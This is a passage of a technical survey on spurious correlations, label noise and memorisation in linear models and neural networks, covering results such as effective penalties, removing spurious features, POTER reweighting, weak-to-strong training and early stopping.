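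On MultiNLI, where negation words are the spurious feature, whitening made no significant difference. Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation may not be a simple feature and that the task may need it. Whitening also magnifies the low-variance directions that led to errors in the unpenalised probes, so the researchers estimated the variances in a way that limits this effect.

### Model size as an effective penalty

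With little or no penalty, two-layer networks still had a clearly positive C on Color-MNIST and on the boats and trucks, unlike linear regression. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* explains this difference with the random features model. As in the work of Montanari and colleagues, each random unit's output splits into a linear part and a nonlinear remainder. The remainder acts like noise in the features, and therefore like a ridge penalty.

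For D input features, n in proportion to D and p much larger than n, the random features model makes almost the same prediction on a new input as linear ridge regression with the penalty

λ_eff = Dρ + Dλ/(pm).

Here m is the squared size of the linear part, and ρ is the squared size of the remainder, divided by m. The penalty Dρ remains even when λ = 0, so that the model interpolates.

The simulations used D = 800, n = 2,000 and p = 20,000. With the common activation function tanh, ρ was about 0.1, the effective penalty was about 100, and C was clearly positive without any explicit penalty. With a nearly linear activation function, the effective penalty was about 10 and C was close to zero. The theorem covers only models with a fixed random first layer, which in this setting can learn only a linear rule, so it may explain the behaviour of trained networks but does not prove the explanation.

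The number of parameters appears only in the second term of the formula. Widening the model weakens an explicit penalty, but an already wide model with λ = 0 has the same effective penalty at any width. Size matters more in narrower models. Jacot, Simsek and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Regularization of Random Feature Models*, proved that a model with p random features predicts, on average over the random draw, almost like one with infinitely many features and a larger penalty:

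λ_eff = λ + (λ_eff/p)·(k₁/(k₁ + λ_eff) + … + kₙ/(kₙ + λ_eff)),

where k₁, …, kₙ are the eigenvalues of the infinite model's table of inner products. If they all equal 1, an explicit penalty of 1 acts like 2.41 when p is half of n, 1.62 when p = n and 1.05 when p = 10n. The infinite model in turn behaves like linear regression with the penalty from its nonlinear remainder, so growth lowers the total penalty towards a floor and not to zero.

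Because C rises and then falls with the penalty, enlarging a model increases its reliance on the spurious feature if its effective penalty is above the value where C peaks, and reduces it if the penalty is below that value. The formulas therefore give no general reason to expect larger models to rely more or less on the spurious feature.

*An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (Subramonian, Bell and colleagues, 2024) gives exact formulas for a different quantity, the gap in test error between two groups. It compares the gap for one model trained on both groups with the gap for two models, each trained on one group. The shared model can have the larger gap even when the groups are equally common and no feature is spurious. An intermediate penalty or training time sometimes prevents this, but some gaps between groups remain however large the model becomes.

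### Memorising features unrelated to the label

C can also be positive for features that are uncorrelated with the label in the population. *How Spurious Features Are Memorized* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2024) studies an irrelevant feature, a background s that is independent of both the core part and the label. A model that fits every training label may still associate a particular background with the label it happened to accompany. Someone who knows only the background could then recover information about the rest of the training example, which is a privacy risk.

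To find out how much a model memorises about one example, they compared the minimum-norm interpolator f with the interpolator f₋ trained on all the other examples. Let φ(z) be the features that the model computes from an input z. As when a linear model fits one noisy label, adding the example (z₁, y₁) moves the weights along u, the part of φ(z₁) perpendicular to the features of all the other examples. The prediction on any input z then changes by

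f(z) − f₋(z) = A(z, z₁)·(y₁ − f₋(z₁)), with A(z, z₁) = φ(z)·u/‖u‖².

The factor y₁ − f₋(z₁) measures the model's instability, or how much its prediction on z₁ depends on having seen that example. The factor A is the feature alignment, which equals 1 when z = z₁.

Now let z have the background of z₁ but a new core part. Bombari and Mondelli proved that for large random features and neural tangent kernel models, A is then close to a positive constant γ, the same for every example. The prediction f₋(z) is unrelated to y₁, so any covariance with y₁ must come from the correction. This gives the bound

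C ≤ γ√(R·Var(y)),

where R is the expected squared test error of the model trained without the example. For equally common labels of +1 and −1, with γ = 0.25, the bound falls from 0.125 at R = 0.25 to 0.05 at R = 0.04. A model that predicts an example well without having seen it has little left to memorise.

The alignment γ depends on the activation function and on α, the share of the input that the background occupies. One can split an activation function into linear, quadratic, cubic and higher parts that are uncorrelated for Gaussian inputs. If two inputs share a proportion α of their entries, their parts of degree j have a correlation of about α^j, so high-degree parts make the inputs look less alike. In the neural tangent kernel model, γ depends on the activation function through its derivative. If that derivative has only a constant and a part of degree j, then γ = α^(j+1). When the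 background fills half the input, γ is 0.25 for j = 1 and 0.004 for j = 7.

Bombari and Mondelli tested this by adding a frame of random pixels around MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. After training, they blanked out the original image and counted how often the model recovered the training label from the frame alone. As the number of training examples grew, test accuracy rose and recovery fell. Switching to the activation function with the higher-degree derivative also reduced recovery, as the formula predicts. Fully connected, convolutional and residual networks showed the same link between better test accuracy and less memorisation, but the researchers tested the activation function's effect only in the simplified models.

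Features unique to single examples can also increase a model's reliance on a correlated spurious feature. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (2024) proves that a linear classifier trained by gradient descent relies only on the core feature when there are no such features. When they are present and the spurious feature is strong enough that the classifier learns it faster than the others, its predictions on new inputs follow the spurious feature. This agrees with Sagawa and colleagues' argument about the parameter norm that memorization requires.

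### The cost of removing a spurious feature

Deleting a spurious feature makes C zero, but it also changes which model training selects from those that fit the training data exactly. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) showed that deleting the feature can lower accuracy even when the labels contain no noise and the remaining features determine them completely.

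Suppose the true rule is y = 2x₁ + 2x₂, and the spurious feature is s = x₁ + cx₂ for some number c. The only training example has x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, so s = 1 and y = 2. Without s, the minimum-norm fit is 2x₁, whose weights have a squared length of 4. Adding s changes the fit to x₁ + s and reduces the squared length to 2. Because s = x₁ + cx₂, this fit predicts 2x₁ + cx₂.

The training example contains no information about x₂. The model without s gives x₂ a weight of zero, while the model with s in effect gives it a weight of c. The correct weight is 2, so removing s increases the error whenever c is between 0 and 4. The definition of s acts as a guess, which can be good or bad, about how features vary together in directions that the training data do not cover.

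In general, let b be the weights that define s = b·x, and let β̂ and b̂ be the projections of β and b onto the span of the training inputs. The minimum-norm fit gives s the weight

w = b̂·β̂/(1 + ‖b̂‖²)

and in effect adds w(b − b̂) to the core weights. Keeping s helps if b and β agree in the unseen directions in the same way as in the seen ones, and if w is not so large that the correction overshoots.

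Removing the spurious feature s can help one group and harm another. If y = 2x₁ + 2x₂ + 2x₃ and s = x₁ + 2x₂ − 2x₃, the same kind of training example leads to effective weights of (2, 2, −2) with s and (2, 0, 0) without it. Removing s therefore harms a group whose members differ mainly in x₂ and helps one whose members differ mainly in x₃.

Khani and Liang proved that even when the data is balanced so that s and y are independent, removing s can either raise or lower the error, depending on the other features.

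Their experiments used small labelled sets of 500 to 1,000 examples. In one, a network predicted from CelebA photographs whether a person was wearing lipstick, with or without an extra input feature indicating whether the person was wearing earrings. The last column shows the results of a remedy called robust self-training. The model that uses the earrings feature labels 50,000 further photographs, and a new model then learns from these labels without access to that feature.

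| Group | Share of data | Accuracy with earrings feature | Accuracy without it | Accuracy without it, after self-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% | 83.2% |
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% | 83.4% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% | 85.2% |
| Only lipstick | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% | 84.8% |
| Only earrings | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% | 58.7% |

Removing the spurious feature lowered average accuracy by one percentage point and raised accuracy in the worst group by 26 points. On pairs of digits and on toxic comments, average accuracy also fell by only about one point or less. The drop on the digits shrank as the labelled set grew, which fits the theory, because more examples leave fewer directions unseen. On CelebA, self-training recovered most of the drop in average accuracy and kept nearly all of the worst group's gain. In the linear model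 with enough unlabelled data, self-training reproduces the full model's predictions exactly, including its bad guesses, so the theory does not explain why the worst group kept its gain.

Removing one spurious feature can also increase reliance on another. Suppose y = 2x₁ + 2x₂ + 2x₃, and two spurious features, x₁ − 3x₂ and x₁ − 3x₃, both equal 1 on the single training example. The minimum-norm fit gives each a weight of 2/3. Removing the second raises the weight on the first to 1 and moves the effective weight on x₂ from −2 to −3, further from the correct value of 2. On CelebA, removing hair colour as an additional input lowered accuracy for people wearing only earrings from 37.0% to 33.3%.

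Later work treats this as a general problem. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) warns that the usual tests check only whether a model avoids known spurious features, so they can miss when it switches to unknown ones. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) calls this switch the "Whac-a-Mole" effect, after the arcade game in which hitting one mole makes another pop up.

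## Noisy labels and spurious features together

Many datasets contain both wrong labels and spurious features. One example is the Waterbirds benchmark, where some birds are mislabelled, as Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*. The two problems make each other worse. An interpolating model has to memorise wrong labels whichever feature it relies on, so label noise reduces the advantage of using the core feature.

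### How noise reduces the advantage of the core feature

Sagawa and colleagues explained reliance on spurious features by how much a model must memorise when it uses each feature, since it has to memorise the examples that the feature gets wrong. Qiao and Low (2024) extend this argument to noisy labels in *Understanding Domain Generalization*. They assume that the core features alone could classify every correctly labelled example. The spurious feature agrees with the correct label in a share γ of the training data, and a share η of the labels is flipped at random.

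Suppose there are n = 1,000 training examples, a fraction γ = 0.9 of them are in the majority, and a fraction η = 0.25 of the labels in each group are wrong. A classifier that uses only the core features has to memorise the 250 examples with wrong labels. A classifier that uses only the spurious feature has to memorise 300 examples, made up of the 225 majority examples with wrong labels and the 75 minority examples with correct labels. It doesn't have to memorise the other 25 minority examples, because the spurious feature contradicts the correct label in the minority and so agrees with the wrong one. The classifier that uses the core features therefore memorises 50 fewer examples, compared with 100 fewer if all the labels were correct.

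In general, the core classifier memorises nη examples and the spurious classifier memorises n(1 − γ + (2γ − 1)η), which is n(1 − γ)(1 − 2η) more.

Theorem 4.2 of Qiao and Low's paper compares this saving with the extra weight that the core features need. Let C be the average amount that memorising one example adds to the squared length of the weight vector. Let G be the squared length of the core weights in the best core-only classifier, minus that of the spurious weights in the best spurious-only classifier. If

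G ≥ n(1 − γ)(1 − 2η)C,

then with high probability the whole weight vector of the core-only classifier is at least as long as that of the spurious-only one. For n = 1,000 and γ = 0.9, the threshold falls as noise increases:

| Flip rate η | Memorised with core features | Memorised with spurious feature | Threshold for G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 100C |
| 0.25 | 250 | 300 | 50C |
| 0.4 | 400 | 420 | 20C |

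If G is 60C, for example, the core-only classifier has the shorter weight vector when the labels are clean, but the spurious-only classifier does when η = 0.25. Gradient descent tends towards short weight vectors, so label noise can change which of the two classifiers it would tend towards.

The minimum-norm classifier usually combines both kinds of feature and has a smaller norm than either extreme. The theorem therefore shows that training will not end at the core-only classifier, but it does not show how much the trained classifier relies on the spurious feature. It also treats C and G as fixed, although the best weights shrink as noise increases. In Qiao and Low's simulations, G changed relatively little.

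Label noise can harm the minority even if it does not change the balance between the core and spurious features. The minimum-norm interpolator depends linearly on the labels, and random flips at rate η multiply the expected value of each ±1 label by 1 − 2η, so the average weights on both features shrink by the same factor. The random weights that fit individual labels do not shrink. This matters most for the minority, where the spurious feature already cancels most of the core signal. In the earlier case with 950 majority examples, 50 minority examples and 100 million features, flipping 25% of the labels would raise the minority error from about 21% to 35% but leave the majority error close to zero.

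Qiao and Low simulated 1,000 examples with γ = 0.99, so only ten belonged to the minority. The inputs had five core features, five equally noisy spurious ones and 3,000 irrelevant ones. With clean labels, the classifier made almost no errors on new minority examples. Flipping labels raised the minority error much more than the majority error. In a version with one core and one spurious feature, it also turned the boundary between the classes towards the spurious feature. Sagawa and colleagues had needed a spurious feature less noisy than the core feature to produce this failure, but here label noise was enough to cause it when the two were equally noisy.

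### Training methods that resist memorisation

Some training methods divide the data into environments, such as photographs from different places, and look for patterns that hold in all of them. A wrong label is peculiar to one example, so a method of this kind might also avoid memorising it. Qiao and Low examined two such methods:

- Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) adds a penalty if rescaling the model's outputs would lower the loss in any environment. For a single example with the label +1, a penalty strength of 100 reverses the usual training step when the output is between about 0.01 and 1.26, which corresponds to predicted probabilities of 50% to 78%. An isolated wrong label rarely pushes the output past this range, whereas a pattern that many examples share may do so. The calculation treats one example as a whole environment, so it is only a rough guide to real training.
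- V-REx penalises differences in loss between environments. At a penalty strength of 100, training reverses in any environment whose loss is more than 0.005 below the average. Memorising labels in one environment lowers its loss and can trigger this reversal.

They compared these methods with ordinary training, Group DRO and Mixup, which trains on blends of pairs of examples. One test used Coloured MNIST, where the task is to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. Colour agreed with the label in 90% of one training environment and 80% of the other, but in only 10% of the test data. Another test used Waterbirds and treated each of its four groups as an environment. The table gives test accuracy, or worst-group test accuracy for Waterbirds.

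| Method | Coloured MNIST, no added noise | Coloured MNIST, 25% noise | Wrong labels fitted at 25% noise | Waterbirds, no added noise | Waterbirds, 10% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97.1% | 39.5% | 74.5% | 86.7% | 61.4% |
| Mixup | 97.3% | 24.7% | 77.7% | 88.0% | 56.9% |
| Group DRO | 97.3% | 48.3% | 54.5% | 84.9% | 61.9% |
| V-REx | 96.7% | 57.8% | 41.2% | 87.4% | 59.2% |
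| IRM | 96.8% | 73.2% | 26.8% | 87.0% | 58.8% |

On Coloured MNIST, the methods that fitted fewer wrong labels were more accurate, although IRM's result had a standard error of nine percentage points. Group DRO only delayed memorisation. When training lasted four times as long, it fitted the noise too, while IRM and V-REx still fitted much less of it.

On Waterbirds this advantage disappeared. Ordinary training did about as well as Group DRO and slightly better than IRM and V-REx. The results on CelebA were similar. With 10% noise, all five methods had worst-group accuracies between 59% and 63%, and ordinary training had the highest. In four other datasets, the test images came from an environment absent from training. For example, models trained on photographs, paintings and cartoons were tested on sketches. Mixup, the worst method on noisy Coloured MNIST, was best or tied for best on all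 four. IRM and V-REx rarely matched ordinary training.

At 25% noise, every method had a worst-group accuracy of about 50% on Waterbirds. The average accuracy was also about 50%, no better than guessing, so this setting cannot show which method resists noise best.

Qiao and Low suggest three reasons why the theoretical advantage did not carry over to real data:

- The networks had learned useful features in pretraining and needed few further steps, and early stopping selected models from before much memorisation had occurred.
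- The spurious feature may not be easier to learn than the core feature. In CelebA, for example, gender may be harder to recognise than hair colour. G would then be small or negative, and the condition in the theorem would fail.
- IRM and V-REx need environments that differ. In a variant of Waterbirds with two mixed environments, the strength of the spurious correlation differed by less than two percentage points, compared with ten in Coloured MNIST.

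Their measurements support the first reason. With 10% noise on Waterbirds, the model from ordinary training matched 33% of the wrong training labels. Its average test accuracy was 64%, so ordinary mistakes alone would make it match about 36% of them. This suggests that the model memorised hardly any wrong labels, so memorisation probably did not cause the drop in accuracy from 87% to 61%. These results are therefore weak evidence for or against the theorem. The hyperparameter search was also limited, and Group DRO did worse on clean Waterbirds than in earlier work.

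### Separating wrong labels from minority examples

When the groups are unknown, many methods first train a model and then give more weight to examples with a high loss, on the assumption that these belong to the minority. Mislabelled examples also have a high loss, so these methods give them more weight too.

In *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading*, Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024) proposed correcting the labels before retraining the network's last layer. To correct them, their method links examples with similar internal features and spreads labels between neighbours.

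Jo and colleagues proposed another approach, POTER, which finds important examples without using the loss. Its reference examples are the minority examples in a small validation set with clean labels and known groups. For each class, POTER finds the way to move the training examples onto the reference examples that minimises the total squared distance between their pretrained features. Each training example then gets a score f, which measures how much this minimum total would rise if the example had more weight. Training weights the example in proportion to exp(−f/t), where the constant t controls how uneven the weights are.

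A landbird on land mislabelled "waterbird" is far from the reference waterbirds on land, so it gets little weight, while a correctly labelled waterbird on land gets a lot. On the original Waterbirds data, the average weights of the two minority groups were about 6 and 10 times what equal weighting would give.

The table gives worst-group accuracy after random label flips in all groups. AFR gives more weight to high-loss examples, while KNN-RAD corrects labels using nearest neighbours.

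| Method | Waterbirds, no added noise | Waterbirds, 10% noise | Waterbirds, 30% noise | CelebA, no added noise | CelebA, 30% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 90.6% | 72.9% | 52.2% | 89.3% | 54.8% |
| AFR | 88.3% | 58.7% | 52.9% | 80.9% | 58.8% |
| KNN-RAD | 91.0% | 82.4% | 68.9% | 83.9% | 70.2% |
| POTER | 90.9% | 89.4% | 85.3% | 90.4% | 78.2% |

Unlike the 2024 benchmark tests, these 2026 results show that a noise-resistant method can greatly improve worst-group accuracy on real images if it also has reliable information about the minority.

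Outside information, such as POTER's validation set, matters most when the wrong labels are concentrated in the minority groups. As the flip rate in those groups rose from 10% to 60%, KNN-RAD's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 88.1% to 7.5%, while POTER still reached 78.3% at 60%. At that rate, about 144 of the 240 minority labels are wrong, and the background predicts the training labels better than the bird does (98% of images against 97%). Nearby minority examples also mostly share the same wrong label, so a method that relies on neighbours reinforces the error. Only outside information can then show that the bird is the core feature.

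### When accuracy on familiar data misleads

People often choose between models by their accuracy on data like the training data, because models that are more accurate on such data are usually also more accurate on shifted data. Researchers call this pattern "accuracy on the line". Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found that noisy labels and a spurious correlation can reverse it.

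Researchers trained networks of different widths on Coloured MNIST until each fitted every label. They then tested them on shifted data, which had clean labels and a weaker link between colour and label than the training data. With little or no label noise in training, networks that were more accurate on data from the training distribution were also more accurate on the shifted data. With a lot of noise, the networks that were more accurate on the training distribution were less accurate on the shifted data.

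The larger experiment used satellite images of five types of site. In 90% of the training images, the type of site went with the region of the world, and the researchers corrupted labels with a probability of 50%. They trained about 400 models, varying the architecture, width, learning rate and strength of regularisation. The shifted test images were from a later period. The relation between the two accuracies depended on the training conditions:

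| Spurious correlation | Label noise | Fit to training labels | Relation between the two accuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Exact | Negative |
| Yes | No | Exact | Positive |
| Yes | Yes | Not exact | Positive, but weaker |
| No | Yes | – | Almost none |

The negative relation appeared only when noisy labels, an exact fit and a spurious correlation were all present. Models that did not fit every label also differed in other ways, such as being smaller, trained for less time or more strongly regularised, so the third row does not isolate the effect of the exact fit.

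Sanyal, Hu and colleagues suggest that once a model relies on an easy spurious feature, it no longer needs many of the harder core features to learn the main pattern. It can then use those core features to memorise wrong labels, much as it uses irrelevant features.

### A lower bound on failures after a shift

Their theorem covers linear classifiers and a shift that changes only irrelevant features, so the correct labels stay the same. It requires three conditions on the trained classifier:

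- It uses k irrelevant features, and the absolute weights on them are between u and U.
- The average shift lowers the output by at least b times the sum of these absolute weights, for some b > 0. The number b measures how closely the shift is aligned against the weights.
- For inputs that the classifier labels +1, the output before the shift is never more than B, and B is at most ubk.

If the shift also varies independently in each feature, with variance s² or less random variation than a Gaussian of that variance, then an input labelled +1 changes sides with a probability of at least

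1 − exp(−k(ub − B/k)²/(2s²U²)).

With u = U = 1, s² = 1, b = 0.5 and B = 10, this bound is 0.71 for 40 irrelevant features and 0.9997 for 100. With 40 features, the shift lowers the output by at least 20 on average, with a standard deviation of about 6.3, and a drop of 10 is enough to change the prediction. If the shift is Gaussian, the probability that the prediction changes is at least 0.94. With 20 features, the average drop may be just 10, so the bound is zero.

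As k grows, the average drop in output grows in proportion to k, but its standard deviation grows only in proportion to √k. Many small weights can therefore make failure almost certain if the shift lowers the output through all of them. The same calculation gives a much smaller risk if the shift has no consistent direction. With 40 features and an average shift of zero, an input with an output of 10 would cross the decision boundary about 6% of the time.

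Label noise helps produce the weights that the first condition requires, because the core feature cannot fit wrong labels and the model must use irrelevant features to fit them. A corollary applies the guarantee to whatever share of inputs lies close enough to the boundary, so the third condition does not have to hold for all of them.

The second condition is the most restrictive, because natural shifts do not depend on a particular model's weights. In simulations with noisy labels, the relation between the two accuracies was negative when the average shift was within 45° of the direction that lowers the output most, and became positive as the angle approached 90°. With clean labels, it was positive at every angle. The satellite images provide some evidence that a natural shift can be harmful too, although nobody measured that shift's alignment with the models' weights.

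### Whether more data helps

In Qiao and Low's simulations, more data lowered the error on the minority even when labels were noisy. In the linear simulations of Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, more noisy data lowered accuracy after the distribution shift. The results are compatible because the two papers study different shifts.

Qiao and Low make minority examples more common at test time than in training, without changing what those examples look like. If n rises from 1,000 to 10,000 at γ = 0.99, the number of minority training examples rises from 10 to 100. The threshold in the theorem also rises tenfold, so the core-only classifier is more likely to have the shorter weight vector. The irrelevant features keep the same distribution at test time, and the effects of their small random weights mostly cancel out on new inputs.

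Sanyal, Hu and colleagues instead changed the irrelevant features. Their inputs had one core feature and 299 irrelevant ones, and 20% of the training labels were wrong. After training each classifier, they moved every irrelevant feature by an average of 0.25 in the direction that lowered the output. This shift resembles an adversarial attack because it depends on the model's weights. Larger training sets contained more wrong labels, which the classifier fitted by using more irrelevant features, with larger average weights. Accuracy on familiar data rose because the core weight became more accurate, but the larger irrelevant weights made the classifier more vulnerable to the shift. With clean labels, more data raised accuracy on both familiar and shifted data.

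Stronger regularisation improved both accuracies, but with noisy labels, larger datasets still lowered accuracy after the shift at every strength tested. More data could therefore improve a model's accuracy when the group proportions change but reduce the same model's accuracy when a shift works against its irrelevant weights. Similarly, more data can make an interpolating model easier to attack.

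### A strong model trained on a weaker model's labels

Labels can also come from another model. In weak-to-strong training, a weaker model (the teacher) learns from a small labelled dataset and then labels a larger one for a stronger model (the student). The student often does better than its teacher. Researchers use this set-up to study how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

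Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, asked whether weak-to-strong generalization still happens when some groups are rare. Their theory uses linear regression on pretrained features. The teacher and the student both have D core features, which determine the label up to noise with variance σ², and products of these with features that reveal an example's group. The true weights on the products are zero, but label noise gives the fitted weights random values. The student represents the groups with fewer features than the teacher does.

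Let q_T be the minority's share of the teacher's n labelled examples, q_S its share of the student's data and q its share of the test data. If D is small compared with n, the teacher's excess error is about

σ²(D/n)·[P + (q − q_T)²S].

P is one plus the number of group features that the teacher uses, and S is the squared distance between the two groups in those features, divided by their variance. P gives the part of the error due to label noise alone, and the other term the part due to the spurious correlation. Both are multiplied by σ². In this model, unequal groups do no harm if the labels are clean, because the teacher finds the correct weights whatever each group's share of the data. Label noise causes errors in the weights, and a difference in group shares increases the effect of those errors.

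The student's error has the same two parts. If the two models represent the groups in completely different ways and the student has plenty of data, its excess error is about

σ²(D/n)·[1 + (q_S − q_T)²S].

The noise part falls from P to 1 because the student cannot reproduce the teacher's random weights on group features that the two models do not share. The other part depends on how much the student's data differ from the teacher's. The teacher's errors are smallest on average for the mixture of groups it trained on, just as a fitted regression line is most reliable near the average of its data. A student trained on a different mixture learns some of the teacher's errors as if they were part of the core pattern.

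Take P = 2, S = 20 and equal groups in the test data. The table gives the excess errors in units of σ²D/n.

| Minority share, teacher's data | Minority share, student's data | Teacher's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| 40% | 10% | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| 5% | 5% | 6.05 | 1.0 |
| 5% | 50% | 6.05 | 5.05 |

With equal shares, the student always improves on the teacher if it has enough data. With shares of 40% and 10%, the student in this example does worse than the teacher even with unlimited data. Balancing the student's data can also remove most of its advantage, as the last row shows. If the two models represent the groups similarly, the formula has more terms, and the best share for the student can differ from the teacher's.

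These results concern models that average noise rather than interpolate noisy labels. The pretrained features have many dimensions, but the useful ones lie in a space with fewer dimensions than there are training examples. The student fits the teacher's predictions, which are a smoothed version of the noisy labels.

Liu and colleagues tested the predictions on Waterbirds and three other image datasets, using pairs of pretrained networks with only the last layer trained. When the teacher had learned from balanced groups, the student's advantage grew with the minority share of its data. When the teacher had learned from the original, unbalanced data, the student's average gain was positive when its own data was equally unbalanced, and shrank as that data became more balanced. Both results agree with the theory, even though the tasks were classification rather than regression.

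They also proposed a remedy that needs no group labels. After the usual training, the student trains again on the examples about which it is most confident, with a loss that penalises confident disagreement with the teacher less severely than usual. This limits the influence of the teacher's wrong labels. When the teacher's data were unbalanced and the student's were balanced, the selection also removed a larger share of the minority examples, which made the group shares in the two datasets more similar. The remedy raised average accuracy in 67 of 70 combinations of networks, datasets and group shares. The average relative gain in worst-group accuracy was 21% on Waterbirds but only about 4% on a dataset of faces.

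## When networks learn the rule and when they memorise the noise

The formulas for linear and random features models mostly describe the model at the end of training. A network that learns its own features passes through many different models during training, and some of them may predict better than the final one. On many tasks, a network first fits patterns that many examples share and only later fits individual wrong labels, so stopping training between these two stages can produce an accurate model from noisy data. The order can be reversed on other tasks, such as simple arithmetic.

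### Why shared patterns usually come first

Suppose 100 training photographs of ducks look almost alike. Ninety have the correct label +1 and ten have the wrong label −1. For each photograph, the gradient of the output is a vector listing how much the output changes with each weight. Suppose also that each photograph's gradient has an inner product of 1 with itself and 0.99 with any other photograph's gradient. A training step that raises the output on one duck then raises it almost as much on the other 99.

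The average label is 0.8, with the correct labels 0.2 above it and the wrong ones 1.8 below. All 100 photographs push the output towards this average, with a combined strength of 1 + 99 × 0.99, or about 99. The deviations from the average add up to zero, so their pushes nearly cancel and leave a strength of 1 − 0.99 = 0.01. If gradient descent on the squared error starts from an output of zero with a step size of 0.01, two steps bring the output to about 0.8 on every photograph. The model then classifies all 100 ducks correctly, including the ten mislabelled ones. Each further step removes only 0.01% of the remaining deviations, so the model starts giving the ten mislabelled ducks their wrong labels only after about 5,900 steps.

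Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak (2019), in *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise*, proved that a neural network can behave in this way. Their theorem makes these assumptions:

- The inputs have length 1 and form K clusters of roughly equal size. All inputs in a cluster have the same correct label and lie within a small distance ρ of its centre.
- The labels are numbers between −1 and 1, and the labels of different classes are at least δ apart. In every cluster, at most a share η of the labels is wrong, with η no larger than δ/8.
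- The network has one hidden layer with a smooth activation function, and training changes only that layer. If the cluster centres are easy to tell apart, a width of order K² to K⁴ is enough, however many examples there are.
- The distance ρ is at most of order δ/K², and smaller still if some centres are hard to tell apart.

At some point in training, the network's output is closer to the correct label than to any other for every input within ρ of a centre, including the mislabelled training examples. When the centres are distinct, the number of steps this takes grows at most in proportion to K.

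The limit on η follows from the averaging in the duck example. Labels differ by at most 2, so a share η of wrong labels moves a cluster's average by at most 2η. The correct label is still the nearest to that average if 2η is less than δ/2, and the proof requires η to be half of that limit. The theorem therefore allows 25% wrong labels when the labels are +1 and −1, but only 2.8% when there are ten evenly spaced labels. The errors within a cluster need not be random, but they must not be concentrated in one cluster, as happens when annotators mislabel mostly the members of a small group.

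Li and colleagues also proved that fitting the noise takes the weights much further from their starting values. If two inputs lie within ρ of each other and their labels differ by δ, the weights must move by at least order δ/ρ to fit both, because a tiny difference in the input must produce a large difference in the output. The early-stopped network's weights move only about √K when the clusters are tight and distinct.

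Their experiments supported the main assumption. They computed the gradients of a network with about 270,000 parameters on 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs of airplanes and cars. Only 10 to 20 directions had a singular value more than a tenth of the largest. They also replaced half of the training labels in a set of handwritten digits with random ones. A network stopped early still assigned nearly all the training images to their correct classes, while one trained for 200 passes fitted the random labels and did much worse on test images.

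### Two stages in a network that learns features

In that theorem, the weights stay so close to their starting values that the features hardly change. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (Han, Huang and colleagues, 2025) analyses a small two-layer convolutional network whose features do change. Training adjusts only the first layer. Each input has two patches. One contains a fixed signal vector multiplied by the correct label (+1 or −1), and the other contains random noise unrelated to the label. A fraction η of the training labels is wrong.

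Gradient descent adds multiples of the signal and of the individual noise patches to the weights. Every correctly labelled example adds to the signal weight and every mislabelled one subtracts from it. With n = 100 examples and a fraction η = 0.1 of them mislabelled, the net contribution to the signal weight is that of 80 examples, while only one example contributes to the weight of each noise patch. But the noise patches may be longer than the signal, and the network learns longer vectors faster. If q is again the length of the signal relative to a typical noise patch, the network initially learns the signal about (1 − 2η)nq² times as fast as it memorises any one example, ignoring constant factors. In one of the paper's simulations, nq² was 20 and η was 0.1, which gives a ratio of 16.

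The memorised noise patch pushes the output towards the given label and the signal pushes it towards the true class, so the two conflict only when an example is mislabelled. While the signal is larger, the network fits every correct label and predicts the true class for every mislabelled example.

The balance changes once the network fits the correct labels well. Suppose its output reaches 3 in favour of the correct class on every example. Under the usual classification loss, a correctly labelled example then pushes on the weights with a strength of 1/(1 + e³), or 0.05, and a mislabelled one with a strength of 0.95. In total, the ten wrong labels push harder than the 90 correct ones (9.5 against 4.3). The signal weight shrinks for a while, and the network keeps memorising the mislabelled examples until it fits at least a constant share of them.

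The proof assumes that nq² and the noise rate are of constant order, the starting weights are small, and the input dimension d is at least about n² log n. At the end of the first stage, the test error is at most exp(−d/(Cn)) for some constant C, and the training loss exactly separates correct labels from wrong ones. At the end of the second stage, the test error is at least half the noise rate. This second bound uses an unusual test distribution in which every input contains a noise patch from the training data plus some fresh noise, so it describes the harm when irrelevant backgrounds recur. If every test background were new, the memorised patches would have much less effect, as in benign overfitting.

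Han and colleagues saw the same two stages in a standard network trained to tell airplanes from cars with 20% of the labels flipped. The share of wrong labels that the network matched fell, then rose to 100%. Their theory covers only random flips, not the mistakes people make, which depend on the input.

### Arithmetic, where wrong labels come first

Both theories assume that inputs with the same label resemble one another from the start. Modular addition breaks this assumption. In arithmetic modulo 113, numbers wrap around after 112, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The pairs (100, 20) and (3, 4) therefore have the same answer but no number in common, and changing (100, 20) to (100, 21) changes the answer.

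Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained two-layer networks on half of the 12,769 possible sums, after replacing a share of the answers with random wrong ones. The networks fitted the wrong answers slightly sooner than the correct ones. This happened with several optimisers, and the gap was widest when few answers were wrong. The networks could solve new sums only long after they had fitted all their training data. Stopping training early would therefore have ended it before the networks could use the rule.

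Liu and Lu attribute the early lead of the wrong labels to how training adds up gradients. In the first steps, they measured a stronger push towards each wrong label than towards each correct one. The task itself may contribute. Among all sums that start with the same number, such as 100, each answer occurs exactly once. With η = 0.3, a correctly labelled example therefore shares its first number and label with only 0.15 other training examples on average, all of them mislabelled. For a mislabelled example, the average is about 0.5, because its label is often the correct answer to another sum. A network that begins by linking single numbers to answers would therefore fit wrong labels slightly better. This advantage shrinks as η grows, which agrees with the experiments.

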